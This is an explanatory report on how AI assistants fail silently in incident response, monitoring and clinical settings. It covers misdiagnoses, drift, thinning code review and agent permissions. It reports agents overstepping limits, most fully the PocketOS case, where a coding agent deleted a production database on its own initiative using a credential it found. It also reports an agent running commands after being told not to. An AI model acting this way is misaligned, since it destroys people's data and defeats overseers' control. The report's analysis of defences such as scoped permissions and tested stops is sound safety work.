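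Palcuie had corrected this diagnosis six or seven times. He could add the explanation to Claude's standing instructions, but he expected Claude to keep confusing correlation with causation in other situations. He also thought a new colleague would immediately accept the capacity explanation.

Acting on the wrong diagnosis might seem to confirm it, because extra servers could absorb some of the reprocessing and reduce the errors while the cache problem remained. To tell the two explanations apart, an engineer would need data that isn't on the graph, such as how many new requests users were sending or how often the servers found what they needed in the cache.

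Palcuie found similar weaknesses in the incident reports that Claude drafts. The reports are readable and convincing, but they tend to settle on one root cause, and Claude doesn't know the history behind a decision such as leaving a backup database untested. He warned colleagues not to share these drafts before a person had reviewed them, because unreviewed reports had already caused what he called "a loss of truth" at the company. If a later investigation uses such a report as background, any false diagnosis in it becomes evidence for another.

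This is one engineer's experience, and Palcuie gave no count of right and wrong diagnoses. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of his employer's product, but he gave the talk in March 2026, and newer models may do better. He also described successes. On New Year's Eve, Claude investigated a burst of server errors and noticed that about 200 accounts were each sending exactly 22 images. It then found about 4,000 accounts created the same way and concluded that the errors came from fraud. Palcuie said he would have looked only at the errors and reported an ordinary bug.

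In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, another of the company's engineers describes a colleague noticing that roughly 44 software tests were not running. Claude traced the problem to a setting someone had switched on that morning. A test that doesn't run cannot report a failure, so in this case the assistant helped explain a silent error.

In the Royal Majesty case, as in the cache case, people had several pieces of information that agreed because they shared a source. But the ship's GPS receiver had detected its fault, and the warning was lost on its way to the crew. When Claude misreads a graph, there may be no fault for any component to detect, so better communication between programs would not help. The error in the ship's position also grew gradually, whereas a language model can diagnose one incident correctly and get the next one completely wrong.

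### Alerts that never appear

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), computer failures began at 14:14 at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. Three of the company's high-voltage lines failed between 15:05 and 15:57. A fourth, the Sammis-Star line, failed just before 16:06, and the blackout then spread across the region.

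One of the failed programs gave operators visible and audible signals of events on the grid, according to IT World Canada. EEPower's *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* reports that employees did not know their line-monitoring software had stopped working. When an alarm program stops, operators see no new alarms, just as they would on a quiet afternoon.

The operators had about an hour between the first line failure and the loss of the Sammis-Star line. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. But the company "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system".

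The alarm failure only partly explains the blackout. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes a fault hidden in about four million lines of code, but notes that the task force mostly blamed poor communications, inadequate training and FirstEnergy's failure to trim trees near its lines. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), from NERC, the body that set reliability standards for the grid, looks for causes in the decisions of people and organisations and does not count "the alarm processor failed" as one. This rule makes sense for an investigator, because a company that only repaired the bug would still have untrained operators and overgrown trees. Because these other failures contributed, the blackout does not show how much damage a silent alarm can do by itself.

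Engineers can detect when alarm software has stopped by sending it a harmless test event every minute and having a separate program raise an alarm if the event doesn't come through. This "heartbeat" would also reveal that an AI alert filter had crashed. But a filter can process every test event correctly and still discard an important alert because it resembles thousands of unimportant ones.

Turning the filter off is also unsafe. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as notifications repeated, so people who receive every alert also miss things. A team would do better to look for a way to check what its filter removes.

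Reading a random sample of the discarded alerts works poorly when important alerts are rare. Suppose a filter discards 10,000 alerts a week, ten of which matter. A reviewer who reads 300 of them has about a 26% chance of finding at least one that matters. If the reviewer finds none, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit for the share that matter at about 3/300, or 1%, which would be 100 of the 10,000 alerts.

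Planting alerts known to matter requires far fewer cases than random sampling. If the filter wrongly discards one important alert in ten, a team that plants 50 has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one disappear. However, planted alerts can only represent problems somebody has already thought of. Random sampling is inefficient, but it can reveal new problems, so a team has good reason to do both.

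### Accuracy that declines after deployment

Model drift is a change in a model's accuracy after deployment, caused by a change in its inputs, setting or version. A review by Sebin and Karaman Sebin describes a 2025 study in which Kolla and colleagues examined a risk model that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationally. The model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who had the predicted outcome, fell over time, and false positives increased. The review does not give the size of either change.

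Positive predictive value can fall even if the model works as well as before. Suppose a model flags 80% of the patients who will become seriously ill and 10% of those who won't. The table shows what happens among 1,000 patients if serious illness becomes half as common.

| | 100 will become ill | 50 will become ill |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 30% |

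A nurse responding to these flags would now find most of them false, although the model still detects 80% of cases. A monitoring report that covered only how well the model separates the two groups would show no change. This is one reason Sebin and Karaman Sebin warn against relying on such measures alone.

Counting false positives can help explain a decline. In the example, halving the illness rate adds only five false positives per 1,000 patients, so a much larger rise would suggest that the model had become worse at recognising healthy patients. The decline could also result from successful treatment. If a flag leads to treatment that prevents the illness, the patient will later look like a false positive.

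Updating a model can correct drift. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which a model that predicts acute kidney injury drifted unevenly, and updating it could improve its performance. But earlier test results may not apply to the updated model.

Such updates are common. In a 2026 study of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin attribute to Li and colleagues, 44.9% of the devices had received software version updates. The study also found links between software defects, recalls and reports of adverse events. An update may fix a fault or improve accuracy, and a device without updates can become less accurate as scanners and patients change, so the 44.9% is not a failure rate. But a hospital needs to know which version its evidence covers and which version it is running. Sebin and Karaman Sebin want incident reports to include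 the version for the same reason.

Accuracy can also fall without a new model version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback. The company admitted that its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). If Anthropic needed weeks to recognise the decline, a hospital or an on-call team that used Claude through another company's product would have had little chance of noticing it sooner.

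### What it takes to notice

People can detect a silent error by comparing the assistant's output with something that does not depend on it, such as a separate signal, a test case with a known answer, or the eventual outcome.

| Error | Independent signal | Known expected value | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| False diagnosis | A measurement the assistant did not use | A past incident whose cause the team has established | Whether the fault returns after the repair |
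| Missing alert | A direct reading from the equipment | A planted alert that should get through | An incident that began with a discarded alert |
| Declining accuracy | A judgement from someone who has not seen the score | The same set of cases, run again after each update | How many flagged and unflagged patients became ill |

An independent signal is usually the fastest of these. It could have alerted the Royal Majesty's officers within hours, but only if someone had compared the two systems. Organisations tend to remove such signals when they decide that the signals duplicate the assistant's work. A team can look for hidden dependence by tracing each source back to its sensors and documents, as the NTSB did after the grounding.

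Testing a model on cases with known answers is a good way to detect a bad update, but not a change in the patients. An unchanged model will give the same answers on last year's cases however different this year's patients are. Anthropic's experience suggests that the cases must also be difficult enough to reveal a bad update.

Outcomes provide the most relevant evidence, but they arrive late. Suppose an assistant starts to miss 10% of serious cases where it used to miss 5%, and a hospital sees 20 such cases a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test, the hospital would need roughly 150 cases, which would take more than seven months to collect. The records may also be incomplete, because doctors order more tests for patients the assistant flags and may never discover what it missed in the others. A silent trial prevents the assistant's output from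 influencing treatment and complicating the results, but it cannot continue once staff act on that output.

### Confidence scores and explanations

Many assistants display a confidence score or an explanation beside their answer. Both usually come from the same model and inputs as the answer, so neither is an independent check on it.

Suppose a diagnostic tool displays 90% confidence and is right in nine out of ten such cases. The score is accurate, and it helps a doctor choose to check the cases marked 60% first. But the tool also displays 90% in the tenth case, where it is wrong. If faulty data caused the error, the same data may have produced the high score, much as the ship's two dead-reckoned positions agreed.

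Drift can make the score itself wrong. In the risk model example, the display showed nurses that 47% of flagged patients would become ill, which was correct at first. If the illness rate halves and nobody recalibrates the display, it will still show 47% when the true figure is 30%.

An explanation can contain only true statements and still support a false conclusion. In Palcuie's cache failures, requests did double as the errors appeared. An engineer who checked that statement against the graph would find it correct and might accept the wrong diagnosis. This may partly explain why image-based explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from a biased model in the JAMA experiment described earlier.

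Explanations are more useful when they are easy to check, like the box around a suspicious spot on a scan. In another of Palcuie's incidents, Claude traced a crash to a file and line of code, which an engineer can open and confirm in a minute.

Palcuie's team also tells Claude to insert a "todo" for a human wherever it is unsure in an incident report, and the report does not become official until people have resolved every todo. He thinks Claude can recognise its own uncertainty, but imperfectly. The todos give reviewers a good place to start, but they don't flag mistakes that Claude states with confidence.

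Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that developers specify how a system should handle inputs outside the conditions it was validated for, including when it should give no answer. This is the closest equivalent to the "SOL" on the ship's receiver. It would catch an unfamiliar type of scan, for example, but not a familiar-looking case that the model gets wrong. The warning also has to reach someone. After the grounding, the NTSB recommended alarms that keep sounding until a person silences them, and a data standard that lets one device recognise when another has stopped sending satellite positions.

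## Assistants that can act on live systems

A wrong diagnosis does damage only when someone acts on it, and an agent with access to a live system can act on its own diagnosis before anyone has read it. Such an agent can turn an old weakness into a loss in four steps: it inherits the credentials of the person who runs it, meets an obstacle, gets around the obstacle with a destructive action that the system permits, and finishes before anyone can respond. An accident at PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses, followed this pattern.

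### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that PocketOS kept with Railway, a cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. This required an API token, which works as a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew that it could also delete volumes.

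A single request to Railway then took nine seconds to delete the production volume and the backups stored with it. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the records from payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its action, though Crane calls the reply a confession. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement, so the only account of the agent's reply is Crane's.

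His post had already spread widely when Railway recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware, from disaster backups it keeps at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. But Crane had alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later the company still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

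### Weaknesses that were there before the agent

Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the deletion command and the overpowered token. Together, the two accounts identify several weaknesses that existed before the agent started its task:

- The token gave access to everything in the account, and anyone or anything that could read the developer's files could use it.
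- Railway's API, the interface for programs, deleted volumes immediately and without confirmation. Customers who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to undo it.
- Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, which Crane says its documentation mentioned.

Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab describes narrower ones that PocketOS could have chosen. He concedes that the process for creating a token did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. He also writes that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable", so it is unclear whether the ordinary backups survived or only the off-site copies did.

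A Railway customer had run into the immediate deletion 11 days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes a database that would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place. The customer tried to fix this by deleting one through the API, but deleted the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website. The forum later marked the thread as solved because nobody had posted in it. The thread doesn't show whether Railway looked for an off-site copy.

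That customer mentions no agent, so this was probably a person's mistake. Railway therefore had a clear description of the weakness before PocketOS lost its data, but changed the command only afterwards. (Cooper says that improvements were already in development.)

Excess permissions are more dangerous when a program with a goal can find them. In this case, the agent searched for a way past the obstacle. A script that used the token to manage domains would have kept doing only that, and the token's other permissions could have stayed unused for years. An engineer might also have looked for another token, but would have had more reason to wonder what it was for.

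### How speed multiplies the damage

The number of changes that people may have to undo is roughly

changes per minute × minutes until someone notices.

An agent that makes 20 changes a minute for six minutes leaves 120 to undo, while an engineer who makes one change every three minutes would leave two in the same time. If each change takes five minutes to reverse, the team needs ten hours to clean up after the agent and ten minutes after the engineer. The difference could be larger, because later changes may depend on earlier ones and the team has to work out a safe order for reversing them.

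The agent also keeps acting until someone stops it, which may be some time after someone notices. If the team needs another four minutes to find out how to cut off its access, the total rises from 120 to 200.

Suppose the team's monitoring normally takes six minutes to reveal a bad change. This was adequate when people made all the changes. After the team adds the agent, the same monitoring allows 60 times as many bad changes. A team that tests only the agent would miss this latent condition.

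The calculation suits a long series of small changes, such as new settings on hundreds of servers. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where there was only one change. Faster monitoring would not have saved the volume either, since nobody can read an alert and intervene within nine seconds. Protection against an action like that has to either stop the command before it takes effect or provide a way to reverse it.

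AI can also speed up changes that people make. In November 2026, a series of outages hit American banks, Microsoft and the National Security Agency. According to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, AI tools are finding security flaws so fast that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 in one monthly update, compared with about 170 a year earlier. A team with the same testing hours could spend about an eighth as long on each fix. *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described having to deploy fixes "instantaneously" instead of testing them as carefully as before.

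In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) cites a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team who linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages. One software executive told her that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches". Delaying a patch is also risky, because attackers can use a known flaw until someone repairs it. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares the outages to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse.

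### Hochstein's forecast

Boris Tane, who has started a company based on the idea, wants AI agents to be the first responders to alerts and to call an engineer only when they cannot solve a problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to do this and expects their agents to fix many incidents. But he also predicts a particular kind of failure:

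1. A complicated fault occurs, and agents that have permission to act alone try to repair it.
2. Their attempts fail and make the problem worse.
3. People join late, either because the agents finally call them or because someone notices that things are going badly.
4. These people have to understand the original fault and the agents' changes together, perhaps while the agents are still making more.

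Hochstein bases this forecast on an argument about control. Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics, is that a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of disturbance. AI agents are complex enough to handle many kinds of fault, but their complexity also makes them hard for people to predict. His main example is a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, where agents pursued their goals in ways no one would expect from a colleague. He does not think better models will solve this, since their behaviour may become more complex without becoming more like a person's.

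Whether he or Tane is right depends largely on whether agents recognise when to call for help. Claude kept misdiagnosing the lost cache for Palcuie, which gives some reason to doubt that they do, because an agent that added servers and saw fewer errors would have had no failed repair to report. However, a team can limit repair attempts without relying on the agent's judgement, for example by cutting off its access after one failed repair.

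The best-known candidates up to late November 2026 match only parts of the forecast.

| Event | Agent acted alone on a fault | Repair made things worse | People inherited a harder problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | Yes, according to a newspaper's sources | Yes, according to the same sources | Not public |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes, on a minor fault in staging | Yes | Recovery was difficult, but the cause was soon clear |
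| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | No, according to Microsoft | Automatic load-shifting strained more servers | Engineers tried several fixes over many hours |

The AWS outage is the closest match if the sources are right, although Amazon blames access controls. PC Gamer's *'The engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention'* quotes one of them in its title.

The Microsoft outage lasted about 24 hours. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* reports that Microsoft said it was not an AI-agent incident. According to Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt*, healthy servers began to fail automated checks, the system moved their load to other servers, and those began to struggle too. This resembles Hochstein's mechanism, but with ordinary automation instead of agents. An AI agent might have recognised that the checks were wrong,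 or might have moved the load even faster.

Rumours also blamed rogue agents for the other November outages. ITPro's *Analysts dispel 'conspiracy theories' surrounding recent tech outages* quotes the research firm Forrester, which called the outages "ordinary failures inside extraordinarily complex systems". Forrester had not investigated them from the inside, but the patching accounts support its view because they describe people installing the changes.

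The lack of a full match is weak evidence against the forecast, because few companies may yet have given agents enough authority for it to come true. *ActionNex* (2026), a Microsoft Research paper on an AI outage manager, describes managing large cloud outages as still "heavily manual". Companies also have little reason to publish embarrassing failures by their own agents.

### Defences that do not depend on the agent

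According to Crane, both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's project rules told the agent to avoid destructive commands. He concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". He also describes a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug. Instructions may still make bad actions rarer, but a defence against a destructive command should work even when the agent ignores its instructions.

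**Narrow permissions** would have been the earliest protection at PocketOS. A token that allowed only domain changes would have prevented the deletion. The account, workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes differ in which systems they reach, but they allow the same actions there. A token confined to staging would also have protected the live database, but PocketOS made the token involved to manage domains, presumably for its live service. A token confined to the live environment could still have deleted the live volume.

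Narrow permissions also create more obstacles for an agent, and the PocketOS deletion began when an agent met one. Such permissions work much better if the agent cannot find other credentials. Railway recommends connecting agents through a service that uses short-lived tokens, stores none on disk, and offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use.

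**Separated backups** were the defence that eventually worked. The ordinary backups were stored inside the volume, so the command that deleted the data could delete them too. Anyone could have found this common-cause failure by asking what happens to the backups when the volume is deleted. The off-site copies did not share this weakness, but PocketOS needed Railway's help to use them. PocketOS would have learned from a practice restoration which copies it could reach, how old they were and whom to call on a Saturday.

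Confirmation has to come from outside the agent. Crane suggests asking the user to type the volume's name, or to approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type the name itself, so only approval through a channel it cannot use would provide real protection. The request should also list what depends on the volume. People who receive dozens of requests a day may start approving them unread, so it makes sense to reserve this step for irreversible actions.

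A delay requires less of people than confirmation does. Railway's API now waits 48 hours before it permanently deletes a volume, as the website already did. The database still becomes unavailable, so customers notice immediately, but they can restore it. Other companies sell similar protection. The Information reported that Rubrik, a data security company, was testing what is in effect an "undo" button for malfunctioning agents. But an undo button can't recall a payment or an email, and a deletion delay doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites.

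**Rate limits** reduce the damage from a long series of changes. If the agent in the earlier calculation could make only two changes a minute, it would leave 12 to undo after six minutes instead of 120. The limit also slows good repairs, so a team might set a low limit for changes to live systems and none for reading logs. Crane complains that Railway had no rate limit on deletions, but such a limit would not have stopped a deletion that took only one request.

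**A tested stop** should cut off the agent's access, since the agent may not obey a message telling it to stop. Engineers need to practise stopping the agent while it is working, because an interruption can leave a job half done, with data removed from one server but not yet copied to another. They should also measure how long the stop takes and include that time in the speed calculation.

Restarting the agent is also risky. Eurasia Review warns of a "blind retry", in which an agent repeats an unfinished task when its connection returns. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent orders medicine and loses its connection before the supplier confirms. If it sends the order again, the hospital may get two deliveries. Software engineers avoid this by giving each order a unique number, which lets the supplier recognise a repeat if its system supports this. Otherwise, someone has to check with the supplier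 before the agent resends the order. After the Microsoft outage, the city council of Hamilton, New Zealand, took a similar precaution. It kept its online services closed over the weekend and reopened them one at a time after checks.

### Graded authority

These defences allow a team to give an agent more freedom with some actions than with others. Under one possible scheme of graded authority:

- the agent reads logs and settings freely;
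- it makes small, reversible changes alone, up to a fixed number;
- it prepares larger changes, which take effect only when a person approves them;
- it has no access to backups or to its own permissions.

The team has to grade each action by its effect in that particular system. Restarting a server is normally reversible, but not if the server holds the only copy of some data in memory.

The AWS team's triage agent for Kiro, described earlier, is a working example. Somarouthu reports that the few tool calls that are not reads "can be gated", meaning the team can require approval for them. The 96.9% share of reads is the vendor's own figure, and a high share is weak evidence of safety. An agent that made 999 harmless reads and then deleted a production database would still have a 99.9% share of reads. The triage agent's read-only access to AWS accounts is better protection.

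An assistant with read-only access can still be very useful. In one investigation, the triage agent matched every error to the servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. That finding led to a latent bug in other software that the service relied on, although the problem had looked like a general shortage of capacity. Somarouthu thinks an engineer could have done the same work, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

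The agent does write some things, including tickets, fixes to documentation and drafts of new playbooks, which engineers review. The team also stores each correction that engineers give the agent and adds it to every later session. This saves engineers from correcting the same mistake twice, but a bad correction would also reach every later session. Somarouthu acknowledges that the process for saving corrections once accepted whatever text was pending. An agent that cannot change live servers could therefore still carry a latent condition in its instructions from one investigation to the next.

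## How organisations change around the assistant

An assistant that gives accurate advice and has narrow permissions can still leave an organisation less prepared for trouble, because the organisation changes around it. When a tool saves time, managers can take on more work, employ fewer people or shorten reviews. These are the normal ways to benefit from a tool, but they use up the spare hours staff once had to deal with surprises.

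### Where the saved time goes

Suppose ten engineers each work eight hours a day and together handle 64 one-hour requests, which leaves 16 hours spare. An assistant then halves the time per request, and the company can use the saved time in several ways.

| | Before | Time kept spare | Volume doubled | Team halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 64 | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| Hours available | 80 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
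| Hours needed | 64 | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| Spare hours | 16 | 48 | 16 | 8 |
| Hours needed if the assistant fails | – | 64 | 128 | 64 |

If the company doubles the volume, the team still has its 16 spare hours and looks as safe as before. But if the assistant fails, the work takes 128 hours a day and the team has only 80. The halved team would also fall behind. It also has less room for unexpected tasks, which take as many hours of work as they did before the team shrank. A 12-hour task would have fitted into the original team's spare time, but it doesn't fit into the halved team's eight hours.

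David Woods, who studies how people work with complex technology, argues that every system runs at its capacity, and that people use any improvement to do more, work faster or work in more complicated ways. He calls this the law of stretched systems. One of his examples is NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, lost in 1999 after one program supplied thruster data in imperial units to another that expected metric units. Investigators also found that the mission had too few navigators, at a time when NASA was trying to fly more missions for less money.

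In Resilience Foundations' *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, Woods pairs the law of stretched systems with a law of fluency, under which skilled people adapt so smoothly that their work looks easier than it is. A manager who watches a stretched team cope may therefore conclude that it can take on more work.

Hoffman (2005) restates the law of stretched systems as the principle that innovations "will always increase the tempo and intensity of activity". "Always" is too strong. California, for example, legally limits the number of patients per hospital nurse, so a hospital there cannot use all the time an assistant saves to shrink its nursing teams. The law of stretched systems also doesn't specify how much of the saved time goes into extra work, so an organisation has to measure this itself.

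Some evidence fits the law. When screening stopped, the Polish colonoscopy centres described earlier filled the free time with patients from their waiting lists. AI had nothing to do with that change, but it is what Woods would predict for a hospital that gains time. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells workplace monitoring software. After workers adopted AI tools, their time on email and messaging more than doubled and their time for uninterrupted work fell by 9%. Other changes at work in the same period could explain part of this.

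### What happened to review at one company

Software companies record every code change and review, which makes the effect on checking easier to measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the product.

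Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI may not account for all of it. When He and colleagues compared developers who had adopted AI with coworkers in the same month, they estimated a 1.46-fold increase.

The number of developers had grown too, so total volume was 3.1 times the baseline. The company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each doubled. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

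| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

At the baseline, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 at the baseline, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review, nine times as many as before. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can read carefully and approve without commenting, so these figures may overstate the loss of attention.

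Reviewers don't seem to have been laxer about AI's work in particular. A pull request that the company had labelled as AI-authored was as likely to get a human review as the same developer's other pull requests that month, so the decline in review affected ordinary changes as well. Some of the decline was deliberate, because the company began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

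The study found no sudden fall in quality. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate drifted down by six points, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat.

But He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are weak evidence about accidents. The study did not count outages. A developer reverts a change only after someone has noticed a fault, and people who read less code may notice fewer faults. A latent fault may also need a trigger that did not occur before April 2026. The study is good evidence that review became thinner as load grew, at a company that had strong reasons to make AI succeed, but it does not show whether the missing reviews would have prevented any harm.

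Human review of code has not declined everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may have caused it. Among heavy users of automation, called "fleet operators" in the paper, the review rate was already only about 50% before coding agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%.

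*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that projects approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when the changes came from developers who owned little of the code. The reverse was true for changes written without AI. Developers who own little of the code know least about what a change might break, so their AI-assisted changes seem to need more review than those of core members. The changes that got less scrutiny may have been minor, though.

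A hospital or control room could track the same things by recording the number of cases or alarms per person, the time spent on each, and the share that someone approved without opening the details.

### How a removed check comes to look unnecessary

The law of stretched systems explains why an organisation wants to cut checks. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how competent people come to accept such changes as safe. In a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, she developed the idea of normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a departure from its own safety standards as normal because nothing bad has followed.

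Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, summarise the Challenger case. Engineers had found and openly documented erosion in the O-rings that sealed the shuttle's boosters. Each safe flight then seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable. On the night of 27 January 1986, the booster manufacturer's engineers argued against launching in freezing weather. Their managers and NASA's wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, although NASA had once required proof that a launch was safe. The launch went ahead, and all seven astronauts died.

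On Vaughan's account, the people involved followed procedure and believed that the launch was safe, rather than knowingly risking a disaster. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had landed safely, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. By the rule of thumb used earlier for discarded alerts, 24 flights without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of up to 3/24, or one flight in eight.

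The same thing could happen with an AI assistant in a hospital pharmacy:

1. An assistant checks every order for a blood-thinning drug, and two pharmacists check it as well. For three months, the second pharmacist finds nothing that the assistant and the first pharmacist missed.
2. The hospital drops the second check for orders that the assistant has passed.
3. A year goes by without a serious error. The managers conclude that the second check was unnecessary and move the pharmacist to another job.
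4. A doctor enters a patient's weight as 154 kilograms when it is 154 pounds, or 70 kilograms. The dose is right for the weight entered, so the assistant passes it. The first pharmacist is busy and sees that the two numbers fit. The second pharmacist used to compare each order with the patient's previous one and would have noticed the difference. The patient gets 2.2 times the correct dose.

Suppose the second check would have caught one such error every two years on average. The chance of a year without one is then about 61%, so a quiet year is likely even though the check mattered. The hospital would need about six quiet years to be reasonably confident that the true rate was lower. A single quiet year does rule out an error every month, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call the inference from past success to safety "logically invalid". But it isn't enough to rule out the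 rare errors that the second check was there to catch.

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, followed a similar course without AI. Its predecessor had hardware that blocked overdoses. The manufacturer removed some of this protection and relied on software instead, and hospitals used the new machine for about two years before the first known overdose. In a March 2026 opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, describes how the machine kept stopping with unexplained error messages. Operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, and one did so several times during a real malfunction. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died.

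Removing a check is not always a mistake. In the MASAI trial of breast screening, most mammograms in the AI group went to one radiologist instead of two, which accounts for most of the reduction in workload. Unlike the managers in the pharmacy example, the researchers compared the new arrangement with double reading before it became routine, and the results described earlier were reassuring. The trial did not address how a screening programme would use the saved hours.

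### Amazon's adoption target and its March meeting

A target for using AI adds to the pressure on checks because it rewards use whether or not the use helps. Amazon, for example, reportedly set a goal of 80% weekly use among its developers. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, citing the Financial Times, reports that some employees responded by setting agents to do unnecessary tasks. This raised their totals in a company ranking of how many tokens, or units of text, each employee's AI tools processed. Those agents can trigger code deployments, so the unnecessary tasks may cause harm.

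Amazon later stopped the ranking, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. Fortune (2026) reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". A usage target also deprives managers of useful information. Engineers who are free to choose will avoid an assistant for the jobs it does badly, so low use in one team gives managers a reason to ask why.

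Dickerson's article also mentions, without naming a source, an internal "deep dive" at Amazon after outages that were "apparently caused by AI assisted coding tools". The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* first made the meeting public, and its claim was more limited. The internal document described earlier, a briefing note for this meeting, listed AI-assisted changes as only one of several factors, along with new uses of generative AI that lacked fully established safeguards. It did not specify the incidents. According to the newspaper, the note also required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

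Amazon replied that the meeting was a routine weekly review, and that AI-written code played no part in any of the incidents, including the one that involved an AI tool. It called reports of new approval requirements false. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes internal documents about a temporary programme that would add "controlled friction" to software changes in roughly 335 critical retail systems. Both accounts could be true if the programme covers all changes, not just those made with AI. The public evidence does not support Dickerson's suggestion that AI tools caused the outages.

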